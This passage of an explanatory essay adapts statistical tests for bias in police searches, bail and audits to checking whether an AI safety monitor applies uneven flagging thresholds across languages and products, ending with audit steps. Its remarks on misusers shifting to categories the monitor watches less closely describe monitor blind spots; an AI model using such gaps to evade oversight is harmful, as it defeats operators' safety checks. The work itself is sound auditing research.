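They also extended the test to the decision to stop someone. Police keep no record of the people they let pass, so the team used census figures to estimate whom officers encountered in each precinct. The estimated threshold for a stop was about 6% for white pedestrians, 2% for Hispanic pedestrians and 1% for Black pedestrians. These figures changed little when the team halved or doubled the assumed share of white people. An outsider who had a monitor's flags but no record of the traffic it let through would need a similar way to estimate that traffic.

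### How much depends on the assumed shape

Gaebler and Goel write that the threshold test's main weakness is that its estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model and the data alone do not determine them. Sharad Goel is one of the test's inventors. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018), which he also co-wrote, makes the same criticism and adds that the test takes considerable statistical knowledge to carry out properly.

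The Swahili example shows how much can depend on the assumed shape. The monitor flags 1,520 of 100,000 Swahili sessions, and 43 of those are violations. At least two sets of assumptions fit these counts.

| | Curves 2 standard deviations apart | Curves 3.2 standard deviations apart |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 1,520 | 1,520 |
| Hits | 43 | 43 |
| Missed violations | 57 | about 8 |
| Effective threshold | 1% | about 0.3% |

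The left-hand column shows the true values in the example. An analyst who assumed that the monitor works as well in Swahili as in English would get the right-hand column and wrongly conclude that it flags Swahili sessions on a third of the evidence. The analyst couldn't tell from the flags which column is right, but could by counting the violations among unflagged sessions. That would take a large sample, because even 57 missed violations are only about one in 1,700 unflagged sessions.

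The threshold test allows the monitor to work better in one language than the other, but it assumes that the difference is proportionally the same in every product. That could easily be false. A monitor might work well on Swahili customer-service chats but badly on Swahili conversations about code, and pooling the two products would then distort the estimates for both.

Simoiu and colleagues accept that different combinations of risks and thresholds can produce the same records, but reply that their restrictions allow the data to determine the estimates. They also report that the main results stayed the same when they made their prior assumptions much vaguer. Pierson and colleagues add that, on the New York data, thresholds from their version had a correlation of 0.95 with those from the beta version, although the two assume different shapes for the distribution of risk.

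That is reassuring about modest changes in shape, but discriminant distributions can approximate many beta distributions fairly well, so this was not a demanding test. The correlation could also be high even if one version gave consistently higher thresholds than the other. And both versions combine group and department effects in the same way, so their agreement is not evidence that the effects do combine that way.

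### Comparing officers

Other researchers avoid assuming a particular curve by comparing decision-makers. *An Alternative Test of Racial Prejudice in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Anwar and Fang, 2005) uses Florida Highway Patrol records that give the race of both the trooper and the driver. Suppose white troopers search white drivers more often than Black troopers do. If both groups of troopers stop similar drivers, white troopers must have a lower threshold for white drivers. If neither group is prejudiced, each applies the same threshold to drivers of every race, so white troopers should also search Black drivers more often than Black troopers do. If they instead search Black drivers less often, at least one group is applying different thresholds by race.

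The records cover 906,339 stops and 8,976 searches in 2000 and 2001. The search rates were:

| Drivers | White troopers | Hispanic troopers | Black troopers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.96% | 0.76% | 0.27% |
| Black | 1.74% | 1.21% | 0.35% |
| Hispanic | 1.61% | 0.99% | 0.28% |

White troopers searched most often and Black troopers least often, whatever the driver's race. The hit rates had the opposite order, as the model predicts. Anwar and Fang therefore found no evidence that one group of troopers was more prejudiced than another.

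They warn that this does not prove fairness. If all troopers were equally biased against Black drivers, the order would be the same for every group of drivers and the test would detect no bias. It would also miss bias in a group of troopers who were more willing than their colleagues to search drivers of every race. A reversal of the order is much stronger evidence of bias, although it does not show which group of officers is biased. Anwar and Fang point to a reversal in data from Boston, where Black officers searched white drivers more often than white officers did, and Black drivers less often.

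The comparison is fair only if all the officers face the same mix of drivers. Florida troopers of different races did not, because they tended to work at different stations and times, so Anwar and Fang resampled the records to even out the assignments. They also had to assume that troopers of every race observe the same signals from a given driver. An AI company could give two monitors the same mix of traffic by dividing it between them at random. But if the monitors used different models, one would probably understand some categories better than the other, and a reversal might reflect that difference in ability.

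### Using randomly assigned judges

Comparing decision-makers can also reveal what happens in marginal cases. Some American courts assign bail judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 white defendants and police later rearrest 12 of them, while a lenient judge releases 70 and police rearrest 15. The lenient judge's ten extra releases lead to three extra rearrests, so the implied rearrest rate among these marginal defendants is 30%. An analyst can make the same calculation for Black defendants and compare the two rates.

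Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, applied this idea to Miami and Philadelphia. Marginal white defendants had a rearrest rate 22 to 23 percentage points higher than marginal Black defendants, which suggests that judges held Black defendants to a stricter standard. The lower figure requires few extra assumptions, but the method determines each judge's weight in the average. The higher figure weights all judges equally but requires more assumptions. Other methods gave different results on the same records. Ordinary regression suggested bias against white defendants, if anything, and Anwar and Fang's test found no bias.

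Canay and colleagues' objection about unmeasured considerations, such as a defendant's job, applies here. In the model that Arnold and colleagues use, a judge's threshold can depend on any feature of the case, and a judge is biased if the threshold differs between white and Black defendants who are otherwise identical. In a model this flexible, the gap in outcomes between marginal white and Black defendants can even indicate bias against the wrong group. Random assignment helps measure those outcomes but does not solve this problem.

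In a correction, Arnold and colleagues kept the flexible model and changed the definition of bias. A judge now counts as biased against Black defendants if the marginal white defendant faces a higher threshold than the marginal Black defendant. This makes the test valid, but the two defendants may differ in more than race. So, as Canay and colleagues point out, a judge whose threshold does not depend on race could still count as biased.

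Their own remedy is to assume that each judge has a single threshold for each race, which does not vary with anything the analyst cannot observe. The difference in marginal outcomes then equals the difference in thresholds. This assumption is partly testable because it implies that more lenient judges have riskier marginal defendants.

The threshold test relies on a similar assumption, since it gives each group in each department a single threshold. The simulations by Simoiu and colleagues only partly address this concern because they varied the threshold at random, whereas a defendant's job may affect both the judge's threshold and the risk of reoffending. An automated monitor's effective threshold may also differ between questions about viruses and questions about plants if its scores are poorly calibrated within biology.

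Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) use random assignment to measure how much release rates differ between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. They find that such differences account for two-thirds of the overall gap in release rates in New York City. Their measure covers unequal treatment whatever its cause, including judges' use of race to predict risk.

### Comparing people of equal risk

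Jung and colleagues also compare people of equal risk, but without random assignment. In their method, risk-adjusted regression, they train a model on the people officers frisked and use it to estimate how likely each person officers stopped was to have a weapon. They then compare how often officers frisked people from different groups with the same estimated risk. Because the records may omit a factor, such as an evasive answer, that affected both the officer's decision and the chance of finding a weapon, they recalculate the disparity for a range of plausible strengths of such a factor.

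In this method, a recorded detail matters only to the extent that it predicts risk. Ordinary regression controls for every detail, which can hide bias, as in the neighbourhood example. Jung and colleagues cite *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which an employer harmed Black employees by requiring a high school diploma that had little bearing on the work. Controlling for education would have hidden that harm.

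In 2.2 million stops in New York between 2008 and 2011, officers frisked 44% of white pedestrians, 57% of Black pedestrians and 58% of Hispanic pedestrians. The odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic pedestrians as for white pedestrians. This ratio fell to about 1.2 after controlling for every recorded detail, but a substantially larger gap remained when controlling only for estimated risk. That larger gap also appeared to hold even if the groups differed considerably in ways the data didn't record.

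The method measures a disparity, not a threshold. Jung and colleagues also simulated officers who ignored race. The odds of a frisk were still 1.6 to 1.7 times as high for minority pedestrians as for white pedestrians of equal risk, because the officers' decisions did not track risk closely enough. The method recovered this disparity almost exactly. A monitor that reacted to harmless words common in one dialect could produce a similar disparity, even with the same threshold for everyone.

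Missing information is less of a problem for monitors than for police, because an operator can store everything the monitor had access to. But if the monitor's cut-off is fixed and reviewers look only at flagged sessions, the operator has no outcomes to train a risk model on for sessions below the cut-off. The operator would have to review some of those sessions too.

### What data each method needs

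| Method | Records | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold test (Simoiu and colleagues; Pierson and colleagues) | Totals of stops, searches and hits for each group in each department | Several groups and departments, and a plausible shape for the risk distributions |
| Comparison of officers (Anwar and Fang) | Search rates and hit rates for each combination of driver's and officer's group | Officers who face the same mix of drivers and observe the same signals |
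| Marginal outcomes (Arnold and colleagues) | Individual decisions and outcomes, with the identity of the judge | Nearly random assignment to judges who differ in leniency |
| Risk-adjusted regression (Jung and colleagues) | Detailed information about every case, with the decision and any outcome | Few important factors missing from the records |

The threshold test is the most practical of these methods for outsiders. Like the robust test, it needs only published totals, but they must be broken down by both language and product. The company has less need of it, because its reviewers can sample sessions near the cut-off and count the violations directly.

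## What changes when those being watched respond?

The methods described so far take people's behaviour as fixed. The threshold test, for example, assumes that a driver's chance of carrying contraband doesn't depend on how often police search. But drivers who expect a search may leave their drugs at home. *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 2001) models this response. If the model is right, infra-marginality disappears and comparing hit rates is enough to detect prejudice.

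### A game between police and drivers

In the model, a driver who carries contraband gains v if police don't search the car and loses j if they do. A driver who carries nothing gets zero either way. If police search drivers of this kind with probability γ, the average payoff from carrying is:

(1 − γ)v − γj

A driver's expected payoff from carrying drugs is zero when the probability of being searched is γ = v/(v + j), where v is the gain from carrying undetected and j is the loss from getting caught. If the gain is $100 and the loss is $900, carrying stops paying once police search more than 10% of such drivers. In a second group, where the gain is $300 and the loss is the same, the threshold is 25%.

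Police gain 1 from each find and lose t on each search, so a search is worthwhile if the chance of finding contraband is above t. Suppose t is 30%.

Police and drivers must both vary what they do. If every driver in a group carried contraband, police would search them all, and carrying would no longer be worth the risk. If none did, police would not search them, and carrying would become worthwhile again. In equilibrium, police search each group just often enough to make its members indifferent between carrying and not carrying, and just enough members carry to make police indifferent about searching. Police therefore search 10% of the first group and 25% of the second, but find contraband in 30% of searches in both.

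No driver has to choose at random whether to carry contraband. Knowles and colleagues explain that drivers in a group may differ slightly in what they gain from carrying it, so that those with the most to gain carry and the rest don't. If more than 30% of a group began to carry, police would search that group more until the share fell back.

In this model, no group stays far above the threshold, because it would attract more searches, which would lower its hit rate. The average hit rate therefore equals the marginal one, and an analyst can ignore everything else the officers saw. A prejudiced officer accepts a lower chance of a find when searching one group. If that officer accepts a 20% chance, the group's hit rate falls to 20%.

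Groups with equal hit rates can still bear unequal burdens. In the example, a driver with nothing to hide has a 10% chance of being searched in the first group and a 25% chance in the second. Knowles and colleagues call it "statistical discrimination" when unprejudiced police search one race more often than another, even among drivers who otherwise look the same to them. They acknowledge that this may be unfair, but they designed their test to detect only prejudice.

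### Searches on Interstate 95

Knowles and colleagues applied the test to Maryland State Police searches on Interstate 95 between January 1995 and January 1999. Police had to record these searches under the settlement of a racial profiling lawsuit. About 63% of the drivers they searched were Black, compared with about 18% of motorists on the road.

| Drivers | Searches | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1,007 | 34% |
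| White | 466 | 32% |
| Hispanic | 97 | 11% |

Chance could easily explain the gap in hit rates between Black and white drivers, so the test gives no sign of prejudice against Black drivers. The much lower hit rate for Hispanic drivers does suggest prejudice. That rate comes from only 97 searches and 11 or 12 finds, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Knowles and colleagues note that when police found drugs on Hispanic drivers, the quantities tended to be very large, although there were too few cases to be sure of the pattern. Officers who cared about quantity might therefore have accepted a lower hit rate for Hispanic drivers.

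The main result also changes if police value only large finds. Knowles and colleagues report that the same analysis then suggests bias against white drivers. Dharmapala and Ross (2003) show why in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, which has the same main title as the Knowles paper. In their breakdown, searches of Black drivers were 9 percentage points more likely than searches of white drivers to find felony amounts of drugs and 6 points less likely to find smaller offences. These differences nearly cancel out if every find counts equally, but white drivers have the lower hit rate if only felonies count.

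The result for Black drivers also does not extend to the rest of the state. The lawsuit was about Interstate 95, but the settlement required police to record searches everywhere. *Reconsidering Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Sanga, 2009) analysed all 5,306 searches of Black, white and Hispanic drivers in the same period. The hit rate was 35% for white drivers, 29% for Black drivers and 10% for Hispanic drivers. Between 1995 and 2006, the gaps were wider, at 38%, 28% and 8%, but on Interstate 95 the hit rates for Black and white drivers still did not differ significantly. Sanga suggests that police may have changed how they searched on the road the lawsuit had put under scrutiny. Differences between locations explained about a fifth of the statewide gap between Black and white drivers.

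### Do drivers and police behave this way?

The model requires drivers to know roughly how often police search people like them. Few drivers can find this out, and if they guess badly, nothing makes the groups' hit rates converge. *Searching for Equilibrium* (Engel and Tillyer, 2008) argues that police search data do not meet many of the test's assumptions, above all that police and drivers have reached an equilibrium.

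Knowles and colleagues give a way to check whether drivers respond to the risk of a search. Hit rates should rise with how suspicious a driver looks if drivers ignore that risk, but should be the same for every characteristic that police can see if drivers respond as the model says. Dharmapala and Ross found that the Maryland hit rate did not depend on whether drivers owned their vehicles, as the model predicts. But it was more than five percentage points lower during the working day than at other times. The model cannot easily explain that difference, because police know the time of day when they decide whom to search.

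Dharmapala and Ross also question the assumption that police can search anyone they want to. Police see only some of the cars on a road. If they notice a given driver with probability m, the driver's risk of a search can never exceed m, even if police search every suspicious car they notice. To make the driver indifferent, they would have to search with this probability once they have noticed the car:

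γ = v / [m(v + j)]

The first group in the example stops carrying only when its overall risk of a search reaches 10%. If police notice just 5% of cars, the formula gives a γ of 2, which is impossible, so these drivers always carry. They are far above the threshold, so infra-marginality returns. If this group is more common among Black drivers, an unprejudiced force will have a higher hit rate for Black drivers, and equal hit rates may conceal prejudice.

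Dharmapala and Ross then distinguish between felonies and lesser offences. If the drivers who always carry all have felony amounts, an analyst can remove them by dropping the searches that found felony amounts, then compare hit rates among the rest. If they all carry smaller amounts, the analyst should instead drop the searches that found smaller amounts. The two methods lead to different answers when applied to the Maryland records.

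| Assumption | Hit rate for white drivers compared with Black drivers | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers respond to searches | About the same | No prejudice |
| Some always carry felony amounts | 4 points higher | Prejudice against Black drivers |
| Some always carry smaller amounts | 13 points lower | Prejudice against white drivers |

The evidence for the second row is weak, because a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The time-of-day figures did not fit any of the three assumptions. Dharmapala and Ross conclude that theory is unlikely to make up for missing data on what officers saw.

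Persico and Todd have continued to defend the test. In *Generalising the Hit Rates Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement* (2006), they extended the model and applied it to police searches in Wichita, Kansas. In *Hit Rates Test for Racial Bias in Motor-Vehicle Searches* (2008), they returned to the Maryland figures and argued that officers who search people just because of their race will find little, so their prejudice will show up as a low hit rate. This is persuasive for crude prejudice, but it does not answer Dharmapala and Ross, because a group with many drivers who always carry contraband could have an ordinary hit rate even if police also searched its other members on weak evidence.

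### Deterring crime or detecting it

The model also assumes that police want to find as much contraband as possible for their effort. They might instead want to stop people from carrying it, and the two aims can call for different searches. Suppose police have time for 100 more searches in one of two groups of 10,000 drivers. In the first group, 30% carry contraband but few react to searches, so the extra searches produce about 30 finds and lead 10 people to stop carrying. In the second group, 20% carry but many react, so the searches produce about 20 finds and lead 100 people to stop. Police who want to minimise crime will therefore search the second group, even though they would find more contraband in the first.

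*Crime Minimization and Racial Bias* (Dominitz and Knowles, 2005), co-written by one of the test's inventors, shows that when police aim to minimise crime, a difference in hit rates is not evidence of prejudice without some further assumption. Unprejudiced police with this aim search each group until one more search would deter the same number of people in either group. Hit rates depend on how many people still carry contraband at that point, which can be higher in either group.

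One such assumption is that the group with more crime is also more varied, with fewer and fewer people at higher levels of determination to offend. Dominitz and Knowles show that, under this assumption, unprejudiced police would never have a lower hit rate in the high-crime group. If police search that group more often and have a lower hit rate there, its higher crime rate alone can't explain the pattern. The robust outcome test checks for the same pattern but relies on a different assumption.

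Maximising finds can be a poor way to reduce crime. *Racial Profiling, Fairness, and Effectiveness of Policing* (Persico, 2002) gives exact conditions under which making police search two groups more equally reduces total crime. Dominitz and Knowles note that, in Persico's model, the search policy that maximises finds can produce the most crime possible.

*Do Police Maximize Arrests or Minimize Crime?* (Stashko, 2017) tested which aim police pursue. For each aim, it derived predictions about how police spending and racial gaps in arrest rates should vary with a city's racial make-up. Data from US cities fitted the predictions for police who maximise arrests and contradicted those for police who minimise crime. This supports one assumption behind the hit-rate test, but does not show whether drivers respond as the test requires.

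### Rules fixed in advance

When a police officer decides whether to search a particular car, the driver has already chosen whether to carry drugs, so searching a car that is unlikely to contain drugs cannot change that choice. *Outcome Tests for Policies* (Lee, Pai and Vohra, 2021) considers a decision-maker who commits to a rule before people choose how to act, such as a police leader who issues guidance or a bank that automates loan decisions. People learn the rule and respond to it, so a good rule takes their response into account.

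Suppose a monitor flags scores at or above a cut-off s. Let b be the base rate, and let p₁(s) and p₀(s) be the heights of the score curves for violations and harmless cases at the cut-off. If behaviour is fixed, the best cut-off satisfies:

b·p₁(s) / [(1 − b)·p₀(s)] = cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

The left side is the odds that a marginal case is a violation. If the operator weighs errors the same way everywhere, those odds should be equal in every category, as Becker's test assumes.

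If people respond, b changes with s. Lowering the cut-off then catches some violations and deters others, and deterrence may be stronger in one category than in another. Suppose an operator accepts 1,000 extra flags if they prevent at least ten violations, whether by catching or deterring them. In a category where nobody responds, flagging should begin at a violation probability of 1%. In a second category, where 1,000 flags at a probability of 0.5% catch five violations and deter five more, flagging should begin at 0.5%. Comparing marginal cases would make the operator look biased against the second category, even though the operator values prevention equally in both.

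Lee and colleagues prove that such differences arise in general when people respond to a rule fixed in advance. If the rule isn't fixed in advance, Becker's comparison remains valid even if people respond, which is the situation Knowles and colleagues modelled. A corrected test also needs each group's false-alarm and miss rates, and an estimate of how fast violations increase as the rule becomes more lenient. That estimate is hard to obtain. Lee and colleagues suggest comparing decision-makers whose thresholds differ slightly, but for an AI monitor this would reveal deterrence only if users noticed the difference.

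The thresholds in this example do differ, so the comparison of marginal cases measures them correctly. But a low threshold does not imply prejudice.

*Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) presents a related model that bears on the coding and biology example. It derives the rule that minimises crime when people weigh the risk of punishment. If the evidence is equally reliable in every group, the best rule applies the same evidence cut-off to everyone. False-alarm and miss rates are then equal across groups, but the probability of guilt at the cut-off differs with each group's base rate. A person cannot control the group's base rate, so using it to decide whom to punish only weakens the incentive to obey the law.

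The coding and biology monitor already follows this rule. In both fields, committing a violation raises the risk of a flag from 1% to 80%, an increase of 79 percentage points. If the operator raised the biology cut-off until the effective thresholds matched, the increase in biology would fall to about 56 points, but nearly 900 harmless biology sessions would be spared a flag. Jung, Kannan and colleagues give such sessions no separate weight because the only aim in their model is to reduce crime. With ten biology violations in 100,000 sessions, there are few people to deter, and an operator who wants to avoid interrupting harmless work could reasonably choose the higher cut-off.

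### What carries over to AI monitors

A monitor with a fixed cut-off applies a rule set in advance, so its operator is closer to the decision-maker in Lee and colleagues' model than to an officer on the road. How much the response matters depends on who is being watched. Persistent misusers have a reason to learn which tasks the monitor is less likely to flag and shift their misuse to those. Most other users do not know how the monitor works, and many could not adapt if they did, since a biologist, for example, cannot stop asking about biology. Some violations are mistakes, as when a coding agent deletes the wrong files, and the risk of a flag does not deter mistakes.

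A double standard can widen even if only a few misusers switch products. Suppose two products each have 100,000 sessions and 50 violations, and the monitor separates violations from harmless sessions equally well in both. The operator uses the lower of the two biology cut-offs above for product A and the higher one for product B. Then 30 misusers move from A to B.

| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
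|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 50 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Missed violations | 10 | 4 | 22 | 35 |
| Hit rate | 3.8% | 1.6% | 19% | 28% |
| Effective threshold | 0.5% | 0.2% | 4.8% | 7.5% |

Misses rise from 32 to 39, and the ratio between the effective thresholds grows from about 10 to about 37, although the operator has changed nothing. Harmless users of product A are now flagged on even weaker evidence, because the people who gave the operator a reason to watch product A closely have left.

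In Knowles and colleagues' model, police would shift effort to product B until the hit rates were equal. An AI company could do something similar by regularly adjusting its cut-offs. Without these adjustments, nothing makes the hit rates converge, and even with them the rates may still differ, because the share of users who never adapt may vary between products. Equal hit rates are therefore a poor standard for judging a monitor. Changes over time are more useful, because if the hit rate in one category rises while the monitor stays the same, misusers may be moving there.

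Temporary differences can also have an innocent explanation. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, show that occasional bursts of intense enforcement can be part of the best strategy for several police objectives, and they find support for the theory in Belgian traffic data. If an operator occasionally tightened a monitor for the same reason, one month's records could show a double standard that disappears in the records for the full year.

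Deterrence probably deserves less weight for many AI monitors than for police. A monitor that blocks a dangerous request prevents the harm whether or not it discourages anyone else, so catching violations is a sensible aim in itself. Users' expectations of consequences matter more when a flag leads only to a later review.

Tests on data from before people adapt can miss these effects. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) simulates decision rules that people try to game, and compares a rule's apparent fairness on such data with the results after people adapt. A rule that ignored people's responses appeared to treat qualified members of two groups equally on the earlier data, but treated them unequally once people had adapted. An operator who checks a monitor's error rates across categories before launch would need to check them again on live traffic.

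## How would one test an AI monitor for uneven thresholds?

An AI company can review sessions that its monitor scored just below the cut-off and count the violations. Researchers who study police searches can't do this, because nobody searches the cars that officers let go. The company can also look up the score and cut-off for every session and review a random sample of unflagged sessions. It can translate a session into another language and score it again, or plant violations to see whether the monitor catches them. Outsiders who see only totals still need the threshold test or something like it.

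### One gap, two causes

Suppose the operator treats a monitor's scores as probabilities, and reviewers find that among sessions right at the cut-off, 1% of coding sessions and 0.1% of biology sessions are violations. These marginal hit rates are direct estimates of the effective threshold in each category. The tenfold gap could come from a calibration error or from a decision to watch biology more closely.

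| | Calibration error | Deliberate choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off in coding | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Cut-off in biology | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Violations among coding sessions that score 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| Violations among biology sessions that score 0.01 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Marginal hit rate in coding | 1% | 1% |
| Marginal hit rate in biology | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The monitor can flag exactly the same sessions whether its scores are miscalibrated or biology has a lower cut-off than coding, so the operator cannot identify the cause from hit rates alone. To find it, the operator can look up the two cut-offs and compare coding and biology sessions that have the same score. Recalibration fixes miscalibrated scores. If someone chose a lower cut-off for biology, perhaps because biology violations do more harm, the operator has to decide whether the reason is good enough.

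Both causes can occur together. If the biology cut-off is 0.005 and 0.1% of biology sessions with that score are violations, the choice of cut-off accounts for a factor of two and the calibration error for a factor of five.

### How banks test their alert lines

Banks already run a similar test on their money-laundering detection software, which raises an alert when a transaction or pattern of transactions crosses a set threshold. CBUAE's *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* (2021), guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, recommends that banks with many transactions consider "above-the-line and below-the-line testing", in which the bank raises and lowers its thresholds in a test environment and measures how the alerts change. HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), from Hong Kong's banking supervisor,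 reports that the banks it reviewed commonly used this method. Those banks also deliberately set stricter thresholds for high-risk customers, so a difference between customer groups does not by itself indicate an error.

U.S. Bank had investigators review a sample of transactions that fell just below its threshold for an alert. According to *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, an average of 50% of the transactions they reviewed in the year to November 2011 led to a suspicious activity report. The bank had capped the number of alerts to suit the size of its staff. Instead of raising the caps, it stopped the testing in April 2012. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* that the parent company would pay a $528 million penalty.

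A suspicious activity report records a suspicion, not a proven crime, so the 50% rate near the threshold overstates the share of real violations. It is also a poor guide to transactions further below the threshold. When the bank reviewed six months of past activity, it generated 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 more reports, or about one report for every 11 alerts.

The caps probably made the thresholds uneven as well. FinCEN found that the bank capped only six of 22 rules, the ones that produced the most alerts. Under a cap, the effective threshold depends on how much suspicious activity competes for the limited number of alerts. An AI company that allowed each product a fixed number of reviews per day would have the same problem.

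### Step 1: Define the categories and violations

The operator should decide what counts as a violation before looking at results, and apply the same definition in every category. Otherwise, a monitor can be perfectly calibrated in each category and still treat the categories differently. For example, if borderline questions count as violations in biology but only clear attacks count in coding, a 1% threshold will catch much milder behaviour in biology.

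American tax audits show how much the choice of what to predict can matter. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it does not know taxpayers' race when it selects them. Among people who claim a tax credit for low earners, much of the gap comes from a policy of looking for overclaimed credits rather than other kinds of underpayment. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that targeting total underpaid tax instead would lower Black taxpayers' share of audits and find more underpayment, though each audit would cost more. Recalibrating the existing scores would not have removed that part of the gap, because they predicted overclaimed credits rather than total underpaid tax.

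### Step 2: Hide the flag from reviewers

Reviewers should not know a session's score or whether the monitor flagged it. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) shows how strongly a flag can affect people's decisions. It examined a tool that helps Wikipedia volunteers find damaging edits. A machine learning system called ORES scores each edit on how likely it is to be damaging, and the tool flags edits that score above a cut-off. Edits just above and just below a cut-off are almost equally likely to be damaging, so a sudden change in how volunteers treat them is probably due to the flag.

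The study covered 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020 and compared edits whose scores were within 0.03 of a cut-off. These are its estimates for English Wikipedia:

| Flag | Edits reverted just below the cut-off | Edits reverted just above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| Likely damaging | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| Very likely damaging | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81% |

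The last row is less reliable because bots on some editions automatically revert edits above that cut-off.

The flags may have drawn volunteers' attention to damage they would otherwise have overlooked, or they may have persuaded volunteers that harmless edits were damaging. If the flags had often misled volunteers, other editors should have undone a larger share of the reverts. For edits by unregistered users, the share of reverts that a third person undid fell slightly at the "likely damaging" cut-off, from 3.1% to 2.8%. So the flags probably helped volunteers find real damage, although the third person may have seen the flag too. In either case, an operator who treated reverts as the record of violations would see violations jump at the cut-off, even though the edits themselves did not suddenly get worse there.

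That also lets the operator check whether the review was blind. The true share of violations should change smoothly across the cut-off, so if the share that reviewers judge to be violations jumps there, the reviewers have probably learned which cases the monitor flagged.

People can also hold different groups to different standards. Just below the "maybe damaging" cut-off, volunteers reverted 13.5% of edits by unregistered users and 4.6% of edits by registered users. If reverts were an accurate record of damage, ORES would be underestimating the risk from unregistered users. But the volunteers who labelled edits for training ORES could not see who had made them, and in a blog post with the same title as the study, TeBlunthuis writes that ORES greatly overestimated the probability that unregistered users' edits were damaging, compared with those labels. That comparison was not limited to edits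 near the cut-off, but it suggests that people who rely on ordinary moderation records can get even the direction of a bias wrong.

In *Governance by Evidence* (2025), an AI pipeline labelled 19,405 records, and a human reviewer checked a sample of 1,000 without seeing the AI's labels or reasons. The researchers then cut one of their main counts to about 42% of the automated figure. In *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), two language models judged 200 flagged combinations of add-ons for AI agents, and a human upheld all 159 verdicts on which the models agreed. That is strong evidence of the models' accuracy only if the human did not know their verdicts.

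The operator cannot always blind reviewers to a session's category or to whether the monitor flagged it. Reviewers will notice that a session is in Swahili, for example. A flagged session may also end early because the monitor blocked it, which lets reviewers infer the flag. The operator can reduce this second problem by showing reviewers each session only up to the point at which the monitor scored it.

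### Step 3: Sample by score band

Next, the operator divides each category's sessions into bands by score and draws a random sample from each band, taking a larger share of the sessions near the cut-off. The scores don't have to be accurate because they serve only to form the bands, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains for audits of a model's answers. The estimates are valid because the analyst samples randomly within each band and weights each band by its size.

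The number of reviews needed near the cut-off depends on the gap the operator wants to detect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the marginal hit rates in two categories. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of reviewed cases per category must be about:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate therefore takes about 2,300 reviewed cases per category. It would take only about 1,100 to distinguish the 1% rate in coding from the 0.1% rate in biology.

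Finding enough cases can be harder than reviewing them. In the bell-curve version of the coding example, only about 590 of 100,000 sessions have a probability of a violation between 0.7% and 1.4%, so the operator would need about 400,000 sessions to find 2,300 in that range. A wider band would supply more cases, but it would bring back infra-marginality, because two categories may have different mixes of cases within the band. A better method is to fit a curve to the verdicts on both sides of the cut-off and read its value at the cut-off.

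Some monitors, such as the reasoning classifier in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, produce hardly any scores near the cut-off. Averaging that classifier's verdicts over repeated runs would create few intermediate scores, since only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed when it reasoned again from scratch. The operator of such a monitor could use a second classifier's scores to form the audit's bands. But with so few cases near the cut-off, the marginal hit rate would mean little, and the operator would have to rely on miss rates and false-alarm rates.

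### Step 4: Estimate the marginal hit rate and calibration curve

For each category, the operator plots the share of sessions in each score band that are violations against the band's average score. The height of this calibration curve at the cut-off is the marginal hit rate. If 23 of 2,300 coding sessions near the cut-off are violations, the estimated rate is 1% (95% interval about 0.6% to 1.5%). For biology, 46 violations in 2,300 sessions would give an estimate of 2% (about 1.5% to 2.7%).

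These intervals allow for chance but not for reviewers' mistakes. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give a formula for the effect of such mistakes. Suppose reviewers recognise a share r of violations and wrongly condemn a share f of harmless cases. If the true rate of violations is p, then:

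measured rate = rp + f(1 − p)

Suppose the true marginal hit rate is 1% in both English and Swahili, and reviewers recognise 90% of violations in both languages. They mistake 0.5% of harmless English sessions for violations but 2% of harmless Swahili sessions, perhaps because fewer of them are fluent in Swahili. The measured rates are then 1.4% in English and 2.9% in Swahili, so the monitor appears to require twice as much evidence before flagging Swahili sessions. An operator who responded by lowering the Swahili cut-off would add false alarms because of the reviewers' errors.

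The same formula allows a correction if the operator knows the reviewers' error rates:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

With the figures above, this gives 1% in both languages. But the operator has to estimate f, and when violations are rare, small errors in f can change the result a lot. If reviewers wrongly judge 10 of 500 Swahili sessions to be violations when experts know all 500 are harmless, f could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 3.6%, and the corrected hit rate anywhere from zero to about 2.2%.

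There is some evidence that the quality of human labels varies by language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) compared three safety models with human annotators at recognising implicit hate speech. The models usually did worse than the annotators, but in French all three matched or beat them. A likely explanation is that the annotators did poorly in French. An operator should therefore measure reviewers' error rates separately in each language and domain, on cases chosen the same way as those in the audit.

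### Step 5: Estimate the misses

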